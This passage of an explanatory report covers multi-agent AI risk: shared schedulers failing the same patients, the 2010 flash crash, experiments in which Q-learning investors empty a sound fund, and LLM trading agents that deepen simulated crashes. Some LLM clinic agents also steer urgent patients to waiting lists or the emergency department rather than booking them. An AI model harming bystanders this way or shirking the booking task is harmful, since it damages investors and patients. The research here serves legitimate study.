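Suppose 10,000 patients each need appointments at three clinics, and each clinic puts 10% of its patients last. If the clinics' rankings are unrelated, about ten patients come last at all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the clinics use the same scheduler and it ranks patients the same way each time, 1,000 patients come last at all three, and the measure rises from 1 to 100. Each clinic's own figures are the same in both cases. The scheduler might, for example, put people with a record of missed appointments last at all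 three clinics, including those who missed them because they were too ill to travel.

Bommasani and colleagues found mixed evidence that sharing parts makes models fail the same people. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples, though their accuracy was nearly identical. Sharing a large pretrained model did not reliably increase this overlap, and in the image tests the failures of models built from scratch overlapped most. The overlap was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a hospital that compared only average waits by race could miss it.

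American hospitals could develop a monoculture, with many relying on the same AI models. ASTP (2025), a US government data brief, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 and scheduling was among the fastest-growing uses. According to TechTarget's *Hospital adoption of EHR integrated predictive AI spikes*, 80% used models from their electronic records vendor, presumably meaning 80% of the hospitals that use predictive AI, and 50% used their own models. These are prediction tools, not RL schedulers, and two customers of the same vendor may have quite different settings.

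In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the idea that monoculture excludes more people. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of candidates go without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The argument also holds for appointments, since each clinic in the example puts 1,000 patients last either way. But a patient who waits an extra month three times in a row may be harmed more than three patients who each wait an extra month once are harmed in total. If so, monoculture increases total harm without increasing total waiting time.

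Hedden and Raghavan also point out that candidates do not all have equal claims to a job. In hospitals, a shared ranking that put the sickest patients first everywhere would be good. The scheduler in the example is harmful because it ranks people by something other than need, and each hospital that buys it repeats the mistake.

### Separate agents or one coordinator

Ten clinics can each run a copy of the same scheduler and still not coordinate, because no copy has access to the other clinics' diaries. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single LLM agent coordinating for all users with separate agents for each user, which either could or could not exchange messages. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios, in each of which several users wanted things from a shared resource that could not satisfy everyone.

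One of the four settings is a fully booked clinic. Urgent patients call during the morning, and each needs an appointment by a deadline. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine patient, rebook them and notify them. A case counts as a success only if the urgent patient gets a slot in time and the displaced patient gets a new one, so the score includes harm to the displaced patient. Teams had 17 to 52 agents. In half of the 24 clinic scenarios, the caller gave all the facts at once, and in the rest they arrived over two to five calls. The table gives success rates for the coordinator and for teams that could exchange messages.

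| Model | Facts in one call: coordinator | Facts in one call: team | Facts scattered: coordinator | Facts scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

Teams did worse than the coordinator in every comparison, and for every model except GPT-5.6-terra, teams did as well or better without messages. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient on a later day rather than displace anyone, and Sonnet 5's agents tended to suggest a waiting list, self-care or the emergency department. The failures did not come mainly from agents grabbing slots for their own patients. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from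 other callers and book before ending the call, Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3% across all 24 scenarios, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Sonnet 5's teams rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, against 74.2% for the coordinator.

The gap was wider when researchers' agents had to share a computing budget. Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible value, while its coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams also had more idle members. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. With a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

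These were LLM agents, so the percentages are weak evidence about RL schedulers. The coordinator could also see every user's request, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from having a single decision-maker and how much came from better information.

### Does one central agent solve the problem?

A central agent has an advantage when the harm comes from how separate decisions interact. A manager of all twenty funds would know that selling everything takes the price to 88, and because the funds would bear much of that cost, the manager might sell slowly or not at all. A regional scheduler could notice that a patient had come last at two clinics and put that patient first at the third. The manager and the scheduler would still not consider people outside the arrangement, such as other investors or patients whom no doctor has referred.

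When the harm comes from an error, centralising spreads it. Suppose ten clinics have separate schedulers, each with a 5% chance per year of a flaw that delays 1,000 patients. On average, these flaws delay 500 patients a year. One central scheduler with the same 5% chance of a flaw also delays 500 a year on average, but when the flaw occurs it delays all 10,000 patients, and no unaffected clinic nearby can take them.

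Hedden and Raghavan see an advantage in the same concentration, because discrimination is easier to find when the outcomes follow from a single ranking. One good audit could protect patients at all ten clinics. They also discuss combining several algorithms into one, for instance by averaging their scores. This can perform at least as well as using the algorithms separately, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

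Averaging the algorithms' rankings cancels some of their random errors, but not a mistake in the reward they share. If they are all rewarded for the number of patients seen per day, so is the package that combines them. A regional scheduler built this way could fill every diary and delay the same kinds of diagnoses throughout the region.

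## How flash crashes happen

The best-known flash crash happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. American share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Researchers later had records of every trade in the futures market where the crash began. The official account centres on a selling program that followed one fixed rule and did not learn.

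### The order book and market makers

An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Each offer, called a limit order, has a price and a quantity. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price any seller will take, and the spread is the gap between them. A market order trades at the best price available, so a large order to sell uses up the highest-priced offers to buy and then trades at lower prices. A stop order becomes an order to sell once the price falls to a chosen level.

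Market makers buy from people who want to sell now and resell a little later to people who want to buy, earning the spread. They supply much of a market's liquidity, but they lose money if the price keeps falling while they hold what they bought. So they limit how much they hold, and sometimes stop trading.

The 2010 crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. One contract is worth $50 times the index, and its price moves in ticks of 0.25 points. According to *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017), roughly 500 contracts were usually available at the best prices that week, and nobody in this market had a duty to keep quoting prices.

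### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and securities. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the report's summary.

Investors were nervous about Greek debt on 6 May. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and the sale took about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using a combination of manual orders and programs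 that took account of price, time and volume.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold anything for long, probably bought the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell roughly 3%. Other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold matching shares and index funds, which spread the fall to the stock market.

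With too few other buyers, the fast traders began to buy from and resell to each other, which the regulators' staff called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds, to 1,056.

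Much of that last drop took half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said that the price fell 12.75 points on sales of only 1,100 contracts. That is one tick for every 22 contracts, in a market where about 500 were usually available at the best price. According to an account published by the SEC, the last 6 points took five milliseconds, as stop orders for about 400 contracts went through, each of which could lower the price enough to trigger the next.

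At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that it was meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which it allowed to move the E-mini's price by no more than 6 points. During the pause, traders could place or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set the reopening price. The price steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop. CME Group (2010) urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' staff also credited the pause with bringing buyers back.

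The recovery in futures came too late for many individual shares. At about 2:45, the sudden fall triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and people had to decide whether to resume trading. They worried that their data were wrong, that the exchanges would cancel trades, or that there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some market makers offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number left the market altogether.

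Market orders to sell then found almost no buyers. Some went through at one cent a share, because market makers who had to quote a price at all times had left placeholder offers, called stub quotes, far from any sensible price. Some orders to buy went through at $100,000. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) lists Procter & Gamble, Accenture and 3M among the large companies whose shares fell sharply and rebounded. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price.

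### The feedback through trading volume

The program set its selling by volume, and its own sales added to the volume. Suppose other people trade X contracts a minute, and fast traders pass each contract the program sells along so that it changes hands m times within the minute. If the program sold S contracts in the last minute, in the next it sells

0.09 × (X + mS)

The table shows where this leads when X is 10,000.

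| Times each contract changes hands (m) | Contracts the program ends up selling per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,636 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Rises every minute without limit |

The tipping point is at m = 11.1, or 1 divided by 0.09. The real m is unknown and must have varied from second to second, so we cannot use the formula to show that the 2010 program passed that point. The program's selling could speed up without passing it, because X was also rising as frightened investors traded more. The regulators' staff found that the program sold faster as volume rose, even though buyers who intended to hold their positions had arguably not yet absorbed its earlier orders.

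High trading volume is usually a reasonable sign that a market can absorb a large order, but not when traders are passing the same contracts back and forth.

### The dispute over causes

Between 2:32 and 2:45, the program sold about 35,000 contracts. Investors who were reducing their holdings, including the program's owner, sold a net 80,000-plus contracts, while those adding to their holdings bought about 50,000. Without the program's sales, the gap of about 30,000 would have disappeared, assuming everyone else had traded the same way.

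But the program went on selling until about 2:51. It must have sold roughly 40,000 contracts in those last few minutes, more than twice as fast as before, while the price was rising rapidly. Even this faster selling did not stop the recovery once buyers had returned. So the order probably triggered the crash, but the lack of buyers determined how far the price fell. Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator's commission, wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

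Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues examined their role using trading records from over 15,000 accounts, covering 6 May and the three days before. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 a day, Market Makers.

Neither group could have absorbed the selling. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers no more than 1,500. Even if both had bought up to those limits, they would have covered less than a fifth of the 30,000-contract gap.

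The researchers then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. They found little evidence that this relationship differed between the fall and the earlier days for the High Frequency Traders, but it did change for the slower Market Makers.

The fast traders may still have made the crash worse. They normally took the last good offers just before a price moved. On the three earlier days, they made 34% of the sales that accepted a standing bid, but 55% of those among the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped. They behaved similarly on 6 May. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of others. The abstract of the published version reports that their trading pattern did not change, but omits this conclusion. The study measures how holdings and prices moved together, so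 it can't show what would have happened without the fast traders. It does suggest that the crash required no malfunction on their part, since a practice that did little visible damage on an ordinary day could deepen a fall when a very large seller appeared.

Even the form of the large order is disputed. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller never sent orders designed to trade at once, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once. They also suggest that the usual link between the prices of E-minis and index funds may have broken down, which would have discouraged the firms that normally trade between the two.

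Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, later became another suspect. He had used a program to place and quickly cancel large orders, a practice called spoofing that gives a false impression of supply and demand. US prosecutors secured his conviction, but according to News Anyway's *When Algorithms Collide* (2026), investigators never established whether he caused the crash or only made conditions worse.

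### What simulations add

In an artificial market, researchers can vary how a seller trades and compare the results, which they can't do with a real crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of attacks on LLM trading agents, includes runs without an attacker. In one, a seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and the price fell 2.6%. In another, a seller sold 220,000 shares over five minutes, and the price fell 9.2% and recovered within minutes.

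The second seller's faster rate of selling accounts for most of the difference. The simulated bargain hunters bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below the share's value. The first seller offered 200 shares a second, so the price had to fall by about $2.50 before the bargain hunters would buy them all. The second offered 733 a second, which required a fall of about $9.17. For a share worth about $100, these figures are close to the simulated falls. If the second seller had sold the same 220,000 shares over 18 minutes, the price would have fallen by about as little as it did with the first.

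The speed of selling mattered so much here because the bargain hunters stayed in the market however far the price fell. Other simulations let traders withdraw. In *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018), market makers had small inventory limits and stopped trading if the price moved more than 24 ticks (6 points, or about half a percent at 2010 prices) in a minute. Such a rule protects each market maker, but it removes buyers when a large seller most needs them.

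*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulates a Bitcoin market with 100 traders of four types. Each market maker cancels its offers when recent volatility passes its own threshold, and these withdrawals do the most to deepen a crash. Traders who buy against the trend then drive the recovery. But the researchers wrote those behaviours into the model, so the result shows that withdrawals could produce a crash, but not how often this happens.

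*Rock around the Clock* (2014) found that when fast traders cancelled more of their orders, the simulated market had more flash crashes but recovered from them more quickly. The recovery may be quicker because old offers to sell at low prices disappear sooner. If real markets behave the same way, a limit on cancellations might prevent some crashes and prolong others.

### What a learning agent might have done differently

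The 2010 program followed its instructions exactly. Its rule did not include price, so the program kept selling in proportion to volume as the market collapsed. The harm to other investors was an externality, but the rule probably hurt the company using it too, since every index point lost across 35,000 contracts cost the company $1.75 million. The company would presumably have changed the rule if it had foreseen the result, so the goal was badly specified even from the company's own point of view.

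An RL agent rewarded for the money each sale brought in would have had a reason to sell more slowly. In the simulated market above, selling 220,000 shares over five minutes brings in about $2 million less than their full value, while selling them over 18 minutes brings in about $550,000 less. An agent could learn this by trial and error without knowing anything about market stability. In this case, the slower sale would also be largely in other investors' interest.

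If the agent had a deadline, a large penalty for unsold contracts could make it sell into an empty order book in the last few minutes. The agent could also learn the mistake from the 2010 flash crash, selling faster as volume rose. That would have worked if its training data came from days when high volume accompanied plenty of buyers, and the agent might never have encountered high volume with few buyers. This habit would be much harder to spot in a neural network than in a written rule.

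Learning might also make market makers withdraw from a falling market sooner. A firm that withdraws slowly is left holding contracts that are losing value, so an agent rewarded for trading profit could learn to cancel its offers to buy earlier. If many agents learned this, the order book would empty faster than it did in 2010, when people had chosen the thresholds for withdrawing. But an agent could also learn that buying near the bottom is profitable, and so help to end the crash. What it learned would depend on how often prices recovered in its training and whether it could survive the losses before a recovery.

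### Later crashes, and whether learning agents caused any

On 15 October 2014, the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back, a flash crash in reverse. According to WatersTechnology's *US Authorities Release Findings on October '14 Treasuries Crash*, the official report did not identify the precise cause of the 12 minutes of disorder.

The British pound fell by about 10% in minutes on 7 October 2016, early in the Asian trading day. Watkins, the head of a currency broker, writes in *The GBP Flash Crash* that the pound dropped from about $1.26 to between $1.10 and $1.20, depending on which firm supplied the price. Early reports blamed remarks by the French president, a typing error or rogue algorithms. Watkins argues that none of these would have been enough to cause the crash without extremely low liquidity. This fits the evidence from 2010, but a broker's article is less authoritative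 than an inquiry.

The S&P 500's 8.6% fall in the week of 16–20 November 2026 was steep, but it was not a flash crash because it lasted for days and had an explanation. UA.News' *Stock markets suffered their biggest drop since 2020* attributes it to worries about technology valuations, spending on AI and interest rates.

No regulator, exchange or researcher appears to have publicly attributed a flash crash to an RL agent. Some headlines suggest otherwise. For example, a News Anyway headline blames the 2010 crash on "rogue trading AI", but the article describes the same fixed program that sold by volume.

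No flash crash has been attributed to a learning agent, but this is only weak evidence that none has been involved, because an RL agent would look like any other account even in the detailed records that Kirilenko and colleagues used. Even if investigators asked each firm how its programs worked, they might struggle to tell whether a learned policy caused a fall in prices or merely traded during it.

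The stronger reason for doubt is that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judges the role of AI agents to be still limited. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist with no trading experience objects to a similar assessment from April 2026 because the committee was looking at institutions, while individuals can now build trading agents at home. The article cites an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a site for betting on events. The hydrologist's system uses a language model, so the article is better evidence about LLM agents than about RL agents.

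Official warnings about AI trading concern what might happen. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an international economic organisation, describes the harm as plausible, not as something that has occurred. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's committee, warned in November that trading agents could threaten liquidity. The direct evidence on learning agents comes from experiments. In one, reported in ECO's *Um algoritmo assustado basta para colapsar as bolsas em segundos* (2026), Q-learning investors all pulled their money out of a sound fund.

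## Experiments in which AI investors start or worsen a run

In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper published in 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues gave groups of Q-learners and groups of LLM agents the same choice between taking their money out of a fund and leaving it in. The Q-learners emptied a sound fund. The experiment resembles a bank run, where people withdraw their money because they expect others to. It does not simulate a flash crash, because it has no order book and no price that drops within minutes.

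### The redemption game

Fifty investors hold one share each. Thirty of them choose whether to redeem their share or stay, and the other twenty always stay. Redeeming pays 1 immediately. To raise that money the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it is selling in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the difference. Their later payoff also depends on the strength of the fund's investments, θ, which lies between 0 and 1. If W investors redeem, each one who stays receives

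2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 active investors all do. Staying and redeeming pay the same when 20 others redeem, so the better choice depends on how many others redeem.

When a fund's strength, θ, is below 0.5, an investor earns more by redeeming, even if everyone else stays. Above 0.77, the investor earns more by staying, even if every other active investor leaves. Between these values, in theory, either all the active investors leave or they all stay.

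The theory also predicts that default risk makes no difference. In the version of the game with default risk, θ is the probability that the investments pay their full return of 2 per unit rather than nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, and the model assumes that investors care only about the average. If each investor instead receives a private estimate of θ with a small error, the theory predicts a single threshold, about 0.57 with these numbers, below which investors redeem. Needless redemptions should also increase as the fund's assets become costlier to sell.

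### What the Q-learners did

The Q-learners started with no information about the payoffs. Each kept one table entry for redeeming and one for staying at every level of θ, and played 500,000 rounds. The researchers repeated the training 25 times. The agents used the update rule described earlier, with a learning rate α of 0.1, but without the term for future rewards, because each round was a separate game. They explored in every round at first and in fewer than 1% of rounds by the end.

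Without default risk, all the agents redeemed when θ was below about 0.558 and stayed when it was higher. This is a fairly good result, since in theory a panic could have occurred at any θ up to 0.77. Anand and colleagues point out that 0.558 is the right threshold for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability. The other agents do behave that way early in training, when nearly every choice is exploratory.

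With default risk, however, the Q-learners kept redeeming together until θ reached roughly 0.85. At θ = 0.8, an investor who stays receives 1.6 on average if everyone stays, and about 1.05 if all the other active investors leave. By redeeming for 1, each of the thirty active investors gave up 0.6 on average. The twenty investors who had no choice lost just as much, because the fund had to sell 37.5 of its 50 units of assets to pay the others.

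The agents were therefore worse off by their own measure and also harmed bystanders. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, calls this outcome "lose-lose" and contrasts it with collusion, where the trading agents profit.

### The hot stove effect

Anand and colleagues attribute the needless redemptions to the hot stove effect. Jerker Denrell and James March named it in 2001 after a cat Mark Twain described, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

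Suppose that θ is 0.8, everyone is staying, and one agent has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6. If the fund then defaults and pays nothing, the agent's estimate for staying falls by a tenth, to 1.44. Four more defaults in a row bring it down to 0.94, which is less than the 1 that redeeming always pays. The chance of five defaults in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but an agent that encounters this state 20,000 times will almost certainly have such a streak at least once.

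From then on, the agent redeems unless it is exploring, so only exploration can correct the entry, as with the broker's agent that stopped selling after a loss. Early in training this happens quickly, and a single good result lifts the entry back to 1.05. After 300,000 rounds, the agent explores in only about 5% of rounds, and it redeems in half of those.

The error is harder to correct when other investors have left. Once 29 others have redeemed, the fund has sold so many of its assets that a successful stay pays about 1.31 instead of 2. One good result then raises the entry only from 0.94 to 0.98, so the agent continues to redeem. Two in a row would raise it just above 1, but the next default would lower it again.

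A single Q-learner is mathematically guaranteed to find the best policy under certain conditions, which include trying every action infinitely often and giving each new result less weight as experience accumulates. The fund's investors met neither condition. The guarantee no longer applies when several agents learn at once, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the same learning rule can then cycle. It also cites research in which chaotic behaviour becomes the norm as the number of agents grows, though it reports no known cases in the leading AI systems of the time. Goldstein (2026) observes that systems of many RL agents are hard to analyse theoretically, which helps explain why so much of this evidence comes from simulation.

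### What the run on the fund depends on

Anand and colleagues varied the game to find out what caused the redemptions. In one test, investors received 0.75 instead of nothing in a default, and the researchers lowered the payoff in good times to keep the average the same. The level of θ at which the agents switched to staying fell by about 0.2, to below 0.77. The size of the loss in a default therefore strongly affected whether the agents stayed, even though the average payoff was unchanged.

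At θ = 0.8, agents at every learning rate first learned to stay, but many later reversed. Those with the highest learning rates, which gave the most weight to new results, reversed first, while the slowest learners were still staying at the end. Anand and colleagues conclude that slow learning only postpones the problem. But their result also suggests that a developer who froze the agents' policies at the right moment would have had investors who stayed, although it would be difficult to recognise that moment without knowing the correct answer in advance.

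Anand and colleagues acknowledge that continued exploration would also have helped, but they consider it unrealistic because exploring costs money. In another test, they let all the investors redeem and the fund run out of cash. The agents then kept redeeming until θ reached about 0.95, even though those at the back of the queue received nothing.

Two features of the game may make the Q-learners look worse than they would in practice. First, an agent in the game learns only from its own payoff. After selling out of a real fund, a trading agent could still look up the fund's price a month later and use it to update its estimate of the return from staying, without risking any money. This would make the hot stove effect much weaker.

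The second is the assumption that only the average payoff counts. At θ = 0.8, the fund has a one-in-five chance of paying nothing, and a person with retirement savings in it might sensibly take the certain 1. The Q-learners' reward contained no penalty for risk, so caution doesn't explain why they redeemed, but a real investor's reward might well include such a penalty.

The game also omits the tools funds can use to discourage a run. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), Kazinnik said the researchers hoped to test redemption fees and gates, which limit withdrawals, and that Q-learners and LLM agents would probably respond differently to them.

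The results were more encouraging when agents had private information. Without default risk, and with errors of up to 0.01 in each agent's estimate of θ, the Q-learners behaved much as the theory predicts. With errors of up to 0.05, they redeemed more than predicted, but at intermediate levels of θ they remained split between some who redeemed and others who stayed. Small differences in information kept the agents from all making the same choice, much as different numbers helped LLM agents spread out between servers in the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues.

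When the researchers combined precise estimates with default risk, however, the Q-learners redeemed at almost every level of θ, even when the fund could sell its assets at little cost. In this version of the game, a regulator would therefore have done very little to prevent runs by making funds hold assets that are easier to sell.

### LLM investors in the same fund

Anand and colleagues used one model, DeepSeek's R1-0528, for all thirty LLM investors. They called it separately for each investor with the same prompt, which stated the payoffs, and repeated the exercise three times.

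Default risk made almost no difference to these LLM investors. The model calculated the average payoff instead of learning it from losses, and its reasoning included nearly exact values for the number of redemptions at which redeeming and staying pay the same. The investors all redeemed when θ was below 0.5 and all stayed when it was above 0.77.

They had trouble with the levels in between. At θ = 0.55, some copies of the model stayed because they reasoned that everyone would see the advantage of staying. Others redeemed, either because they assumed the rest of the group was as likely to leave as to stay or because they were preparing for the worst case. The researchers had set the model's randomness to zero, so they attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between calls. A fund manager could not have predicted how many investors would leave.

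Giving each agent a private estimate of θ, with errors of up to 0.05, made the agents' reasoning more alike. At θ = 0.55, all thirty now assumed that the others would redeem below some threshold. Based on their own estimates, fourteen stayed and sixteen redeemed.

The wording of the prompt also affected the outcome. When the researchers removed every reference to funds and presented an abstract choice between A and B, fewer agents chose the equivalent of redeeming. They suspect that training on human ratings has made the model more cautious about money. A version that described the fund in prose, without equations, gave results similar to the original.

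The LLM agents' steadiness under default risk depends heavily on their prompt, which included the exact probability of default. No real investor knows this probability. An LLM agent that had to estimate the risk from news and past prices might overreact to a recent default too, but the experiment did not test this.

### LLM traders that sell into a falling market

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tests LLM agents in the simulated share market with bargain hunters from the previous section. The agents' decisions came from three existing models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Researchers did not train the agents by reinforcement learning in this market, so they had no experience of losses there.

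The researchers first showed each model a range of market situations, with recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and recorded how often it chose to buy, sell or hold. They then simulated hundreds of agents that made these choices at the same rates, each deciding every four minutes.

The models responded very differently to a falling price. When the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the holding was already losing money, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases. Gemini sometimes sold in the same situation, but if it had only just bought its shares, it often bought more after a fall. Luna never traded on price changes alone.

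These habits determined how the market responded to a large outside seller. Without DeepSeek agents, a sale of 120,000 shares lowered the price by only 2.6%. With 200 of them in the market, the same sale caused a flash crash, defined here as a fall of at least 5%, in 32% of runs, and with 300 it did so in 94%. Gemini agents bought some shares as the price fell, but with 600 of them the sale still caused crashes in 58% of runs. Luna agents had no effect.

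The agents also deepened a fall that was already severe. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents for the sale of 120,000 shares and for a faster sale of 220,000. It also shows the effect of two limits that operate outside the language model.

| Agents and limits | Smaller sale: DeepSeek | Smaller sale: Gemini | Larger sale: DeepSeek | Larger sale: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
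| 400 agents, no limits | 6.7% | 4.6% | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| 400 agents that must stop trading after a 3% loss | 3.3% | 3.3% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents whose new orders freeze for ten minutes after a sharp fall | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The loss limit, which also capped each holding at 300 shares, removed most or all of the agents' effect, and the freeze removed all of it. But the freeze also halted 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times in an hour even without a shock.

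The loss limit had to stop an agent from trading without making it sell. When the researchers replaced it with a stop order set at a 3% loss, the agents' sales triggered more sales, as in the example of the twenty funds, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks.

The agents overreacted to accurate news as well. When the share's value really fell by 8%, 400 agents without limits drove the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value. The paper also finds that attacks on trading agents can cause crashes.

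Some of the percentages are imprecise because the researchers had only nine answers from each model for each market situation. When they resampled those answers, the crash rate for the smaller sale ranged from 40% to 100% with 300 DeepSeek agents, and from 0% to 100% with 800 Gemini agents. The evidence that DeepSeek's tendency to sell after a fall can turn a modest decline into a crash is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for Gemini is much weaker.

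The outcome also depends on how much other investors are ready to buy. With 400 DeepSeek agents present, the smaller sale lowered the price by only 2.2% when the researchers doubled the bargain hunters' demand, and by 18% when they halved it. Agents that made a decision every minute instead of every four minutes deepened the larger crash to 35.9%, because they sold again before buyers had absorbed the earlier orders.

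Mixing the three models reduced the average fall after the larger sale from 17.3% to 12.8%. But variety did not always help. The researchers also gave Luna five investor personalities, including a momentum trader who follows recent price trends. With 400 of these agents, the smaller sale caused a crash in every run, whereas it had caused none with the original Luna agents. The new mixture included traders who sold when the price fell.

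### Minority games and early models of learning traders

Researchers were studying crowds of learning agents well before LLM agents existed. One standard model was the minority game, in which each player picks one of two options and those on the less crowded side win. According to *Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (2018), the game dates from 1997 and grew out of a 1994 puzzle about the El Farol bar, which is enjoyable only when it isn't too full. The paper studied whether Q-learners playing the game would organise themselves well.

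The following year, *Flash Crashes in Multi-Agent Systems Using Minority Games And Reinforcement Learning* (Barberis Canonico and McNeese, 2019) applied the approach to flash crashes and treated it as a way to test AI safety.

The choice of game strongly affects what learning agents can do. In a minority game, the crowded option pays badly, so an agent has a reason to leave it, although all the agents may then switch to the other option together. In the redemption game, staying pays less as more investors leave, so each departure encourages the next. A real market contains both incentives, because traders can profit by selling before others do and by buying when nearly everyone else is selling. A simulation that includes only one incentive will exaggerate either the panic or the recovery.

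*Mini-Flash Crashes, Model Risk, and Optimal Execution* (2017) analyses the problem mathematically. Its agents use a wrong model of the market and update their estimates from the prices they observe, rather than using Q-learning. Very brief crashes occur if the agents are too unsure of what they already know, badly underestimate how far everyone's trading moves the price, trade for a long time, and have little aversion to risk. An agent that underestimates the effect of selling can mistake a temporary drop for bad news and sell more. In some cases, the agents driving the crash all end up buying or selling at the same accelerating rate. These results assume the agents keep the wrong model throughout, so an agent that recognised the effect of its own trading would be less exposed.

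### Learning agents that steadied prices

*Once Burned, Twice Shy?* (Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that learning agents can calm a market. The researchers trained RL traders in a simulated share market where a few traders follow the crowd and sometimes cause bubbles, pushing the price far above or below its true value. One agent trained only on days without bubbles, and others had bubbles on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of their training days. The researchers then tested each agent separately in 1,000 runs set up to produce bubbles.

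The agent trained without bubbles had learned to follow short-term trends, so it bought as prices rose and made bubbles worse. The agent trained only on bubbles traded against long price movements. Its tests produced fewer bubbles than the first agent's, and those that formed were about 20% smaller and 26% shorter on average. Its average profit was also higher, at 98.8% of its starting cash compared with 44.6% for the first agent, though both agents' profits varied enormously between runs.

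Neither agent was directly rewarded for keeping the market stable. The experienced agent steadied prices because betting against a bubble was profitable, so in this market its pursuit of profit largely served other people's interests too.

That result depends on how the bubbles ended. The simulation barred the crowd-following traders from placing orders after 12,000 seconds, a little over three hours, so every bubble burst the same day. An agent that bet against one never faced weeks of losses while the price kept rising. In a real bubble, it might run out of money before the price fell, or learn from its early losses to stop betting against the crowd.

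In both this experiment and the redemption game, agents change their behaviour after losses. In the simulated share market, trading against bubbles earned more on average than following short-term trends, so the agent trained on bubbles had learned something true. In the redemption game, however, staying in a strong fund pays on average, so the Q-learners that left had drawn the wrong conclusion from a few bad results.

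Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Agent-Based Market Simulation*, studied how learning agents cope with sudden selling. Their market had four RL market makers and ten other RL traders. An outside program sold 30,000 shares a second for five seconds and then stopped for 400 seconds, a cycle it ran 88 times. The researchers tested untrained agents, agents that had trained for ten hours and then stopped learning, and agents that continued to learn during the sales.

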